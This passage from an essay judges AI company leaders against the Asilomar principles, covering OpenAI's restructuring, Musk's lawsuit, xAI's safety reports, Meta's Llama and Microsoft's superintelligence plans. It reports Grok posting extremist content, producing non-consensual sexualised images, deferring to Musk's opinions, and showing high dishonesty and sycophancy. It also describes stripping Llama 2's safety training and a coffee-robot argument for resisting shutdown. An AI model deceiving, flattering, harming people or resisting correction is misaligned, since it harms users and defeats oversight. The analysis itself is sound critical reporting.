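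The foundation's independence is also limited, since seven of its eight directors initially sat on the company's board as well. One of the seven was due to leave the company's board within a year, leaving six on both. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. This isn't quite right for the whole period since 2019, because the non-profit's board did once dismiss the chief executive. However, the attempt failed, and most of the directors behind it were gone by 2025.

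Microsoft's rights are harder to reconcile with principle 23. Before the recapitalisation, OpenAI's published rules excluded AGI from its licences to Microsoft. Fortune (2025) reported that the 2025 deal gives Microsoft access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including AGI models that an independent panel has verified. OpenAI gave up the restriction on its largest investor's access to AGI in exchange for a simpler structure and more freedom to raise money.

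OpenAI has used that freedom to raise $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion in March 2026, and in June it filed confidentially for a stock market listing. According to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which drew on the Financial Times, as of 1 December OpenAI was seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had hoped for $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more. It had also postponed the listing to the first half of 2027. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation* reported in November that OpenAI had raised $15 billion, but the later Exame report describes the round as still open.

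At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 26% stake would be worth $325 billion. The foundation probably owns less than 26% now, because selling new shares ordinarily reduces existing owners' percentages. OpenAI is still losing money, with an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, so the foundation's wealth depends on investors' expectations rather than current profits.

The recapitalisation was partly in line with principles 15 and 23. It gave a charity a very large stake and kept it in formal control, but it also removed the limit on private returns and gave one company lasting access to the most powerful models. Altman shares responsibility as chief executive and as a member of the board, which approved the terms unanimously. Sutskever and McCauley had left by then.

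OpenAI has a better record under principle 14. By its own count, 1.2 billion people use its products each week and almost 100 million pay, so more than nine in ten users pay nothing. Access this wide is in line with the principle, though the number of users doesn't show how much they benefit.

### The dismissal of Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Four of the six directors voted to dismiss him: Sutskever, McCauley, Helen Toner and Adam D'Angelo. The other two were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who resigned in protest.

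Sutskever gave his reasons under oath in October 2025, when Musk's lawyers questioned him for the lawsuit. He had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, and he didn't show Altman the memo because he expected him to make the problem disappear. He also testified that much of his evidence came from one colleague, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he hadn't checked all of it with the people concerned. He thought the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced.

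Toner gave more examples in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about safety processes. OpenAI said Altman had held the fund only as a temporary legal arrangement and had no financial interest in it.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but not the full report. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It concluded that they had the authority to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct did not require it.

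Toner's account and the review conflict less than they seem to. The directors may not have thought that any particular product was dangerous, but they no longer believed what Altman told them, including what he told them about safety. A board needs information it can trust to judge whether a product is dangerous.

Altman has accepted a small part of the blame. When OpenAI published the summary, he said he should have handled a disagreement with one director "with more grace and care". In a blog post in January 2025, he called the episode a failure of governance by well-meaning people, including himself. His defenders can also point out that more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless he was reinstated. Sutskever signed it three days after the dismissal and said he deeply regretted his part in removing Altman.

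The employees had a financial motive as well as loyalty, since many were about to sell part of their stakes at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, and only D'Angelo kept his.

Principle 4, on trust and transparency among AI developers, arguably covers a dispute over a chief executive's honesty, though principle 23 doesn't. If Sutskever's memo was accurate, Altman's conduct went against principle 4. The full review is secret and Sutskever relied heavily on what others told him, so the verdict is "impossible to judge".

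The events are much better evidence about the 2019 structure. The non-profit's directors owed their duty to humanity, not to investors, and they had an undisputed right to dismiss Altman. But they could not make the dismissal last, because they depended on employees who had their own stakes in the company and could take their knowledge to its biggest investor.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million before leaving the board in February 2018. He first sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that case in June, and filed another in federal court in August. Two claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman reached trial in 2026, that they had breached a charitable trust by using his donations to build a business and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. Musk also claimed that Microsoft had helped with the breach.

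Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to undo the 2025 restructuring. He also asked for up to $134 billion in "ill-gotten gains", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), or $150 billion, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

OpenAI's lawyers replied that the donations had no conditions attached and that OpenAI needed the new structure to compete with Google DeepMind. They also argued that Musk, as the head of xAI, was trying to sabotage a competitor, and that he had wanted a for-profit OpenAI himself as long as he controlled it.

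The last argument is well documented. In emails from 2017, which OpenAI published in December 2024, the founders discussed a for-profit company, and Musk asked for a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the chief executive post. On 20 September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that this would give him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", which he feared Hassabis might create, and said it would be a bad idea to make one possible for Musk. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that in early 2018 Musk also proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever refused.

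This exchange took place eight months after the Asilomar conference and is the closest any of the four came to arguing over principle 23. Sutskever's refusal was consistent with the principle, and he took a risk by refusing, since Musk was one of the main donors and soon stopped funding the project. Musk's request is "impossible to judge". The principle concerns who benefits from superintelligence, not who controls it, and Musk told the others that his control would diminish quickly. But with one person in control, humanity would benefit only if that person chose to share.

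Some documents also supported Musk. In private notes from November 2017, Brockman worried that it would have been a lie to tell Musk they were committed to the non-profit if they then created a for-profit company a few months later. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers cited the notes in January 2026 when she allowed the case to go to trial. They make it harder to argue that Musk invented his complaint in 2024. His motives are still open to question, because in February 2025 he led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the non-profit's controlling stake. His lawyers said he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI remained a charity.

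The trial lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the decision was legally the judge's (Field, 2026). Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding at once and, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it.

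Musk had three years to sue for breach of trust and two years for unjust enrichment. Counted back from August 2024, these limits meant he would lose the first claim if the harm had occurred before August 2021, and the second if it had occurred before August 2022. He said he had understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023, but the jurors evidently didn't accept this as a reason for waiting. OpenAI had announced the capped-profit company in March 2019 and, in the announcement, thanked Musk by name for his past help.

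Fortune (2026) reported that the jury did not rule on the merits of the complaint, so the verdict doesn't show whether OpenAI kept its promises. Musk still wrote afterwards that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves "by stealing a charity" and that the only question was when they had done it.

Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. According to DW, the judge had suggested that this would be difficult because the date a time limit runs out is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. It is unclear whether he filed the appeal. xAI has an appeal before the same court in a separate case about trade secrets.

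### Who can enforce a promise to humanity

Almost nobody can go to court over OpenAI's mission. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice says that OpenAI's are "all of humanity". The attorney general is elected by the voters of Delaware, which has about a million people.

Jennings and Bonta still achieved more than anyone else. The directors of 2023 had the legal power to act but lost to the staff and Microsoft. Musk could afford a long lawsuit but filed too late, when he was already a competitor. The attorneys general got written commitments from OpenAI because they could threaten to block a transaction it badly wanted.

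Even with those commitments, the foundation controls the company only as long as it holds the Class N shares, which its board may decide to give up. Giving them up would presumably count as a change of control, and the foundation must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before agreeing to one. Bonta would then have time to sue, but the memorandum doesn't let him veto the change.

The Asilomar principles seem to have had no role in these events. Press reports of the verdict don't mention them, and Musk's claims depended on what OpenAI's founders had promised him and the public. Someone may have mentioned the principles during the three weeks of testimony, but they could hardly have affected the result, because they don't address a company's legal form.

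Principle 15 doesn't define broad sharing, so Altman can cite the foundation's 26% as an example of it and Musk can cite the other 74% as the opposite. If the principle had capped investors' returns at 100 times their stake, removing the caps in 2025 would have been a clear breach.

In May 2024 McCauley, who signed the same text, wrote in The Economist with Toner that they had once thought OpenAI's unusual structure might let it govern itself. They now believed that self-governance could not "reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and wanted governments to regulate AI companies instead.

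## Musk and xAI

Musk is the easiest signatory to hold responsible for what his company did. He helped pay for the Asilomar conference and signed the principles six years before he founded xAI in 2023, and he has run the company ever since. Google can overrule Hassabis, and a foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, but nobody at xAI has comparable power over Musk. The verdicts on xAI's conduct therefore depend on what the principles cover and how good the evidence is.

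### The safety framework and its two numbers

xAI promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish a safety framework. In February 2025, xAI (2025) released a draft that applied only to "future models not currently in development", which excluded Grok 3, its newest model, and anything it was already building. Most of the limits were placeholders such as "X%", with an example in brackets. xAI said it would publish an updated version within three months.

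The Midas Project, a watchdog group, put the deadline at 10 May and pointed out that xAI had missed it, as Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. The final version came out on 20 August. In it, xAI (2025) set two numerical conditions for releasing a model:

- It must answer fewer than 1 in 20 questions from a set of restricted biology and chemistry queries.
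- It must be dishonest in fewer than half of its answers on MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.

The first condition is sensible. xAI wrote the questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and identified particular steps towards a weapon, such as getting round export controls, that its filters should block. The second condition is very weak. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", meaning AI that pursues harmful goals of its own. The condition is also a weak standard of honesty, because a model that lies 49 times in 100 would meet it.

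xAI also weakened parts of the draft. It had proposed testing whether its models valued power and would accept correction, but the final version has no such tests. In the draft, xAI said that if it learned of an imminent disaster it "would immediately notify" the police or other agencies, and that it would shut down a system that made a catastrophe much more likely. In the final version, it "may" do these things.

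Musk said in 2024 that there was a 10 or 20 percent chance of AI ending humanity, so by his estimate principle 21 requires a very serious plan. xAI's framework had a plan for the risk of losing control of AI, but it was contrary to principle 21. The framework's plan for biological and chemical misuse was partly in line with the principle, because xAI had a specific limit and specific safeguards.

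The numbers became more important when California passed SB 53, a law that requires the largest AI companies to follow their own safety policies. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), most of its requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Outside analysts thought xAI had one of the few models above that computing threshold. In December, xAI (2025) revised the framework to comply with the law and kept both limits.

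Six months later, xAI (2026) replaced the framework again. The new version covers more dangers, including large-scale manipulation, and xAI promises to proceed only if it finds the risks "acceptable". But the sections on assessing and accepting risk contain no numerical limits, so it is now much harder for an outsider to show that xAI has broken its policy. A company that has to obey its own rules has an incentive to make them hard to break, but there is no evidence that this was xAI's motive.

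### Safety reports from Grok 4 to Grok 4.7

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. Fortune (2025) noted that FLI's latest safety index had found serious gaps at every major company, so xAI's competitors were not models of good practice either. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) followed on 20 August, six weeks after the release. Google took about three weeks to publish a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The verdict under principle 6 is the same, "partly in line", but xAI's delay was longer and the model had worrying abilities. Grok 4 scored 60% on a test of practical virology on which expert virologists average 22%.

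xAI broke its new policy almost at once. The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* (2025) reports that the company's own documents showed Grok Code Fast 1 violating the terms. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, said xAI was "trying to do so quietly". Releasing the model was contrary to principle 21, because a limit does nothing to reduce a risk if the company ignores it. In September, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) rated the overall risk from another model as low.

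xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published in November, shows how close the next model came to the honesty limit. In its reasoning mode, Grok 4.1 was dishonest on 49% of the MASK questions, one point below the limit and six points worse than Grok 4. The biology filter missed 3% of direct requests for restricted information, which met the other limit, but it missed 20% when the requests included an attack designed to fool it. xAI had not specified whether the limit covered such attacks. It should, because somebody who wants a biological weapon is likely to try more than one way of asking.

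xAI also admitted in the Grok 4.1 card that a mistake had led it to test earlier models' refusals only in English, though its test set had six languages. Nobody had forced xAI to correct this, and doing so was in line with principle 4, on transparency.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) added harmful manipulation to the risks it assessed. The August report on Grok 4.6 was more detailed still, and by then the company was calling itself SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) covers cyberattacks, biology, self-harm and attempts to get round the safeguards, and includes some results that got worse. On one set of attacks, the share of harmful requests that Grok fulfilled rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. The company gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version of the model, and it says they confirmed its findings on cybersecurity.

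The scores for honesty look much better than before, but SpaceXAI had changed the test:

| Model | Dishonesty | Sycophancy (agreeing with a user's wrong answer) | Practical virology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | 7% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1, reasoning mode | 49% | 19% | 61% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.67%, revised scoring | 0.01%, internal test | 65.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.90%, revised scoring | 0.04%, internal test | 67.4% |

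Under the revised scoring, an answer doesn't count as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This is a reasonable correction, but without scores for old and new models on the same test, nobody can tell how much of the improvement is real. SpaceXAI also claims that Grok 4.6 is below the "safety thresholds" for dangerous knowledge in its June framework. Readers can't check this against the framework because its risk sections give no figures.

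A test by LatchBio, a biology software company, gives some outside support for the newer safeguards. One half measures whether a model refuses disguised dangerous requests, and the other measures whether it completes ordinary work. SpaceXAI reported that Grok 4.6 was the only model to score above 50% on both halves. LatchBio found that nearly all the refusals came from Grok's own reasoning rather than a separate filter.

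The documentation then became less detailed again. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) announced a model with a new, larger base and "an entirely new safeguard stack", but it had only two short paragraphs on safety and no link to a model card. These changes are good reasons for a full report, since results for Grok 4.6 may no longer apply. The Grok 4.6 release was in line with principle 6, but the Grok 4.7 launch was only partly so, because the company published a few favourable scores and little that anyone could use to verify them.

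### Grok's extremist posts in 2025

Under Principle 11, AI systems should be compatible with human dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity. On 8 July 2025, the day before the Grok 4 launch, Grok's account on Musk's social network X praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI apologised on 12 July and explained what had happened. A change to the software around the model, live for 16 hours, had reintroduced old instructions. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, so it copied extremist users. xAI removed the instructions, reorganised the system and published the new prompt. Poland's government asked the European Commission to investigate.

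The explanation was in line with principle 7, on finding out why an AI system has done harm, since it was quick, specific and embarrassing to the company. But the posts went against principle 11, and xAI had already had a warning. In May, Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt and promised new checks on such changes and a team to monitor Grok around the clock. Less than two months later, another bad change got through. Days before the July incident, Musk had announced that Grok had "improved" significantly, after complaining that its answers relied too much on the mainstream media. He may not have known about the old instructions, but he had publicly pushed for the change in tone.

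### Sexualised images of real people

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, mostly women, and Grok often posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Even if these estimates were ten times too high, the harm would still have been very large.

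X first warned that it would punish users who made illegal images. On 9 January it restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it said it had blocked Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Reuters journalists then tested Grok and reported in early February that it still made sexualised images of people even after being told that they did not consent. Grok generated a widely quoted apology in reply to a user's prompt, so the apology is not evidence of what the company thought had gone wrong.

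Regulators acted within weeks:

- **UK.** Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January.
- **US.** California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, demanded on 16 January that xAI stop producing and distributing such images.
- **EU.** The European Commission opened proceedings on 26 January into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's features.

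None of these steps was a finding that the company had broken the law. Separately that month, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable", citing poor age checks and content moderation failures.

The images were contrary to principle 11, whatever the regulators decide, because undressing someone in public without their consent plainly violates their dignity. This misuse was foreseeable, since Çelebi had mentioned a report in May 2025 that Grok would remove women's clothes from photographs on request. Musk controlled both the model and the network that published the images, so he could have had the feature switched off on the first day. The company partly followed principle 7. It disclosed the new restrictions, but in January it didn't explain why it had launched the feature without them.

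### Colossus and its gas turbines

xAI built its first large data centre, Colossus, in a disused factory in Memphis, Tennessee. By its own account, it installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in 122 days and doubled the number in another 92. Speed alone falls outside principle 5.

The local grid couldn't provide enough electricity for xAI's first Colossus data centre initially, so the company brought in gas turbines. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents local opponents, published aerial images showing 35 turbines on the site, none of which had an air-pollution permit. The company and county officials argued that temporary turbines didn't need permits during their first year. In July, after the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, threatened to sue, the county gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency clarified that such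 turbines are not exempt merely because they are temporary. Meanwhile, xAI had brought more turbines to Southaven, just across the border in Mississippi, for its second Colossus.

xAI ran the turbines before a regulator had checked, through the permit process, that they wouldn't harm people nearby. In everyday language, this is cutting a corner on a safety standard to get ahead in AI. But principle 5 calls for cooperation between AI developers, which suggests that the standards it refers to are for AI systems. Both readings are reasonable, so the verdict is "impossible to judge", though the people breathing the exhaust have a stronger case under clean-air law than under the Asilomar principles.

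### Government and military work

From January to May 2025, Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a Trump administration team that cut federal staff and contracts. Principle 17 concerns the power that comes from controlling highly advanced AI. It does not cover Musk's job at DOGE, because his power in Washington came from the president and his own wealth.

The use of Grok by Musk's team at DOGE may have conflicted with the Asilomar principles. Reuters reported in May 2025, citing anonymous sources, that DOGE was using a customised version of Grok to analyse government data and had encouraged staff at the Department of Homeland Security to use it without the department's approval. The department denied that DOGE had pushed any particular product. If the report was right, Musk was giving his own company an advantage, and possibly access to citizens' data, while advising the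 government, which would be contrary to principle 17. It is impossible to judge whether he did, because the sources are anonymous and the department denied part of the account.

Grok spread further in the federal government after Musk left. In July 2025, six days after the extremist posts, xAI announced a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, similar to its competitors' contracts. In September, xAI agreed to supply Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents each. Axios reported in February 2026 that xAI had agreed to let Grok be used on classified systems for all lawful purposes, a condition Anthropic had refused. As with the Google and OpenAI agreements, the verdict under principle 18 is "impossible to judge".

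Musk's position is more awkward than Altman's. He signed FLI's 2015 letter against autonomous weapons and, like Hassabis and Legg, its 2018 pledge. In February 2026, Bloomberg reported that SpaceX and xAI were competing in a Pentagon contest to build software for directing swarms of drones by voice. A person who orders an attack on a particular target is still making the decision, but telling a swarm to clear an area may leave that decision to the drones. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* warns against using the model for autonomous high-stakes decisions without appropriate human oversight, and Musk could have said publicly whether the same limit applied to the drones. The contest entry is impossible to judge under principle 18 without knowing how much the software would leave to the machines.

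### The merger with SpaceX

SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026 in a deal that valued the two companies at a combined $1.25 trillion. Musk justified the deal mainly by arguing that AI would need data centres in space. xAI had already absorbed X in March 2025, so one group now owned an AI developer, the social network where its chatbot posts, the Starlink satellite network and a rocket company that the US military relies on.

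The merger with SpaceX gave xAI a richer parent and much closer ties to the military. xAI's actions can still be attributed to Musk about as much as before, because he runs SpaceX and holds most of its votes, and the merger added nobody who could overrule him.

xAI also has no legal duty to the public of the kind that Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had started as a benefit corporation but had given up that status by May 2024, about ten weeks after Musk first sued OpenAI. Principle 23 doesn't prescribe a legal form, so this didn't breach it, but the public now has only Musk's word that xAI would share the benefits of superintelligence.

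### Whether a truth-seeking rival is a safety measure

Musk defends xAI on the grounds that it makes AI safer. He said in April 2023 that OpenAI and Google needed a competitor that sought the truth above all, and that an AI trying to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out people because "we are an interesting part of the universe". If he is right, building Grok is a way of managing the risks covered by principle 21.

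Being interesting to an AI would do little to protect people, since scientists find mice interesting and still experiment on them. An AI that was only curious about people might keep some of them alive without caring whether they were free or happy, so xAI would also have to give Grok some concern for human welfare.

It isn't clear that xAI has made Grok especially truthful either. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI confirmed that the model had been trying to align itself with the company, and changed its instructions. The next version, Grok 4.1, was more than twice as likely as Grok 4 to agree with a user's mistake. More recent evidence is mixed. In SpaceXAI's own test, Grok 4.6's rate of made-up claims was 1.7%, lower than that of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 (3.4%) but higher than those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5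 (1.1%) and Grok 4.6's predecessor (0.98%).

Musk's argument for creating a rival is stronger than the one about curiosity. He has feared since at least 2017 that one person or company would control AGI, and more competitors make that less likely. But a competitor improves safety only if it is at least as careful as the others. Google and OpenAI both allow themselves to consider a rival's weaker safeguards when setting their own. Neither is known to have used xAI as an excuse to weaken its safeguards, but xAI's late reports, broken limit and image scandal could give them one.

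## LeCun, Suleyman and Sutskever at Meta, Microsoft and Safe Superintelligence

Musk has run xAI since he founded it, but LeCun, Suleyman and Sutskever have all changed companies since they signed the principles. LeCun stayed at Meta for almost nine years after the conference, without much control over its products. Suleyman went from DeepMind to Google, then Inflection, then Microsoft. Sutskever left OpenAI to start Safe Superintelligence. What each man was responsible for depends on the year, and what he did after moving is evidence of how much the principles mattered to him personally.

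### How LeCun could sign principles 20 and 21

LeCun told the BBC in June 2023 that fears of AI taking over the world were "preposterously ridiculous". He had nevertheless signed principle 21, which names existential risks and says that planning for them must be commensurate with their expected impact. His argument, which he has made in many interviews and posts, runs roughly as follows:

1. Language models learn to predict text. They understand little about the physical world and plan badly, and more training of the same kind won't make them as intelligent as people.
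2. An AI system powerful enough to threaten humanity would need a different design, which nobody has yet.
3. Intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. People have that desire because they evolved as social animals, and machines will have only the goals that engineers give them.
4. Engineers can therefore build the safeguards into the new design.

LeCun sketched such a design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). The system predicts the outcome of each possible action, and a component that training can't alter scores those outcomes. If step 2 is right, safety work belongs here, and planning for extinction caused by a chatbot would waste effort.

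Two other Asilomar signatories, Russell and Bengio, debated this with LeCun on Facebook in 2019. Russell objected to steps 3 and 4. He argued that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, even if it has no desire for power, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. LeCun answered that nobody would be stupid enough to give a very powerful machine such a goal without safeguards, and that engineers would correct mistakes as they found them. Correcting mistakes this way works for machines that people can still correct, but Russell was worried about a machine that resists correction.

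Principle 21 could also call for precautions even if the risk is as small as LeCun believes. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, lists his estimate of the chance of catastrophe as below 0.01%, less likely than an asteroid wiping people out. By the calculation Patrick Lin applied to the principle in 2017, a 0.01% risk to eight billion people is an expected loss of 800,000 lives. The true figure could be far lower, since LeCun gave only an upper limit, but governments already pay people to track asteroids, which are also a small risk.

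LeCun's work on AI that people can control meets principle 21 if his estimate of the risk is right, but falls well short if Bengio's is right. The principle doesn't specify whose estimate to use, so the verdict is "impossible to judge". LeCun wasn't being inconsistent when he signed the principle.

### The case for giving models away

LeCun pushed Meta to release its Llama language models, which is his best claim to have followed principle 14, on benefiting as many people as possible. He told a US Senate committee in September 2023 that AI would become shared infrastructure, like the internet. He expected AI assistants to come between people and most of what they read, and he thought a handful of companies in California shouldn't control them all, for much the same reason that a country needs more than one newspaper. Open models also let researchers and small companies build on work they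 couldn't afford to do themselves. By March 2025, Meta had counted a billion downloads of Llama, though that figure can include repeat downloads by the same person.

The main objection to open release is that a company can't take back a model once people have copies. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200 and kept its general abilities. A company that runs a model on its own computers can at least watch for misuse and close accounts. LeCun replied that the models of the time gave criminals little they couldn't find with a search engine. That was a good answer for Llama 2, but it gets weaker as models improve, so it can't justify a permanent policy of open release.

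Licences offer little protection against military use either. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence, a use Meta's terms prohibited. Within days, Meta announced an exception to those terms for American defence agencies and their contractors. Principle 18 does not apply here because it covers only lethal autonomous weapons, but the exception shows how quickly a company can revise its own restrictions.

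The release of Llama 2 was consistent with principle 14. Zuckerberg made the decision, and LeCun deserves some credit because, by his own account, he argued for the release in a long internal debate.

### What LeCun could decide at Meta

LeCun gave up day-to-day management of Facebook's AI laboratory in 2018 to become chief AI scientist. A separate product group built Llama 2 and its successors. In August 2025, Reuters revealed an internal document whose rules had allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages. The rules plainly contradicted principle 11, on human dignity and rights, but nothing connects LeCun with them.

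LeCun knew more about Llama 4. When Meta released it in April 2025, the version the company had entered in a popular chatbot ranking differed from the one the public could download. LeCun told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results had been "fudged a little bit". Presenting them this way went against principle 4, on transparency among developers. LeCun had no known part in it, and his candour is useful, but he spoke only after leaving Meta.

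Meta's safety framework, the *Frontier AI Framework*, dates from February 2025 and covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta sorts models by how much they would help someone carry out a specific catastrophe:

- A "high" risk model would help significantly. Meta won't release it until safeguards have reduced the risk.
- A "critical" risk model would "uniquely enable" the catastrophe. If Meta can't reduce the risk, it will stop developing the model.

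Meta's promise to stop development is stronger than Google's rules for a model in training. But the word "uniquely" sets a very high threshold, because a model doesn't reach it if an attacker could do the same thing with another company's model. The framework also leaves out the risk of AI escaping human control, which LeCun considers the least plausible. The framework is partly in line with principle 21, and there isn't enough evidence to credit or blame LeCun for its contents.

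By July 2025, Zuckerberg was writing that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. He had put Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, in charge of a new superintelligence laboratory, and LeCun now reported to Wang. Muse Spark, which Axios described in April 2026 as the first model under Wang, was closed. Meta still released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, that August, according to Hindustan Times. Keeping a model closed doesn't breach principle 14, because a company can also benefit people through free services.

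LeCun's case for openness had a weakness. He wanted to keep AI out of the hands of a few companies, but his remedy depended on one of them, Meta, continuing to give its work away, and he had no power to ensure that it would. Zuckerberg had written in 2024 that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, so openness cost Meta less than it would have cost OpenAI.

LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to start Advanced Machine Intelligence, which works on AI that learns how the physical world behaves. The company raised about $1 billion in March 2026 and has said it will publish research and release code. As its executive chairman, LeCun will be much easier to hold responsible for whether it does so.

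### Suleyman at DeepMind and Inflection

Suleyman went on leave from DeepMind in August 2019, two years after the ruling on the Royal Free's patient records, and moved to a policy post at Google that December. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had hired an outside lawyer to look into complaints that he bullied staff. He apologised and said he had driven people too hard. None of the 23 principles covers how a manager treats employees, so this conduct can't be judged against them either.

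In 2022 Suleyman co-founded Inflection AI as a public benefit corporation, the legal form that OpenAI's business later took. The company made Pi, a chatbot designed for friendly conversation, and joined the voluntary White House commitments in July 2023. Inflection scored 36.7% in the study by Wang and colleagues, equivalent to 11 of the 30 indicators.

Within eight months, most of the people who would have had to keep those promises had left Inflection. In March 2024, Suleyman, his co-founder Karén Simonyan and most of the staff moved to Microsoft. NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* (2026) describes the deal as an acquisition of Inflection's intellectual property and staff. Legally, Microsoft took a licence, reportedly for about $620 million, and hired the staff. Britain's competition authority nevertheless treated the deal as a merger and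 cleared it.

Suleyman left Inflection, a public benefit corporation, for Microsoft, an ordinary company that had made the same White House commitments. Inflection's conduct under him was partly in line with principle 4, because it made its promises in public but documented little of what it did to keep them. Some of the gaps in documentation may date from after he left.

### "Humanist superintelligence"

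Suleyman had a much clearer policy on advanced AI by the time he was building it at Microsoft. In November 2025 he announced a superintelligence team and the goal of "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that serves people and stays within limits they set. The next month he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing a system that might escape its control. None of the leaders who refused to pause had named a condition for stopping in their replies to the 2023 pause letter.

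Suleyman explained his reasoning in January 2026. He thinks containment (being able to limit what an AI system can do) has to come before alignment (giving it goals that are good for people) because, as NDTV Profit quotes him, "You can't steer something you can't control." He prefers AI for particular fields, such as medicine, and calls a superintelligence that improves itself, sets its own goals and acts independently of people "the anti-goal".

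Microsoft's policy is very close to principle 22, which requires strict control of self-improving AI, and to principle 16, under which people should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI. It is harder to tell whether the policy has changed what Microsoft does.

The timing of Suleyman's humanist policy is a reason for caution, because he announced it within weeks of Microsoft becoming free to pursue AGI independently. An agreement with OpenAI had restricted Microsoft's own work on AGI until October 2025. According to The News International's *Mustafa Suleyman says Microsoft is building its own AI superintelligence*, the revised agreement let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with new partners, and Suleyman described building superintelligence there as his personal mission. A company that enters the field late has good reason to present itself as careful, though Microsoft may also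 mean what it says.

Microsoft's medical system is the best-known example of Suleyman's approach, and he presents it as superintelligence without the dangers of a general system. It reached about 85% accuracy on difficult published cases, against roughly 20% for human doctors, but the doctors weren't allowed to consult books or colleagues. More importantly, the system got its best result by directing o3, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, so it was a specialised use of the kind of AI that Suleyman wants to avoid having to build.

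Microsoft has since built general models too. It trained MAI-1-preview on 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2025. In June 2026, Suleyman announced seven more models, including a coding model and MAI-Thinking-1, the company's first reasoning model, according to TechRadar's *We need an AI that places humanity first* (2026). He also predicted that the computing power used to train frontier models would grow a thousandfold within a few years. He told the audience that Microsoft's AI would serve people, "not replace them".

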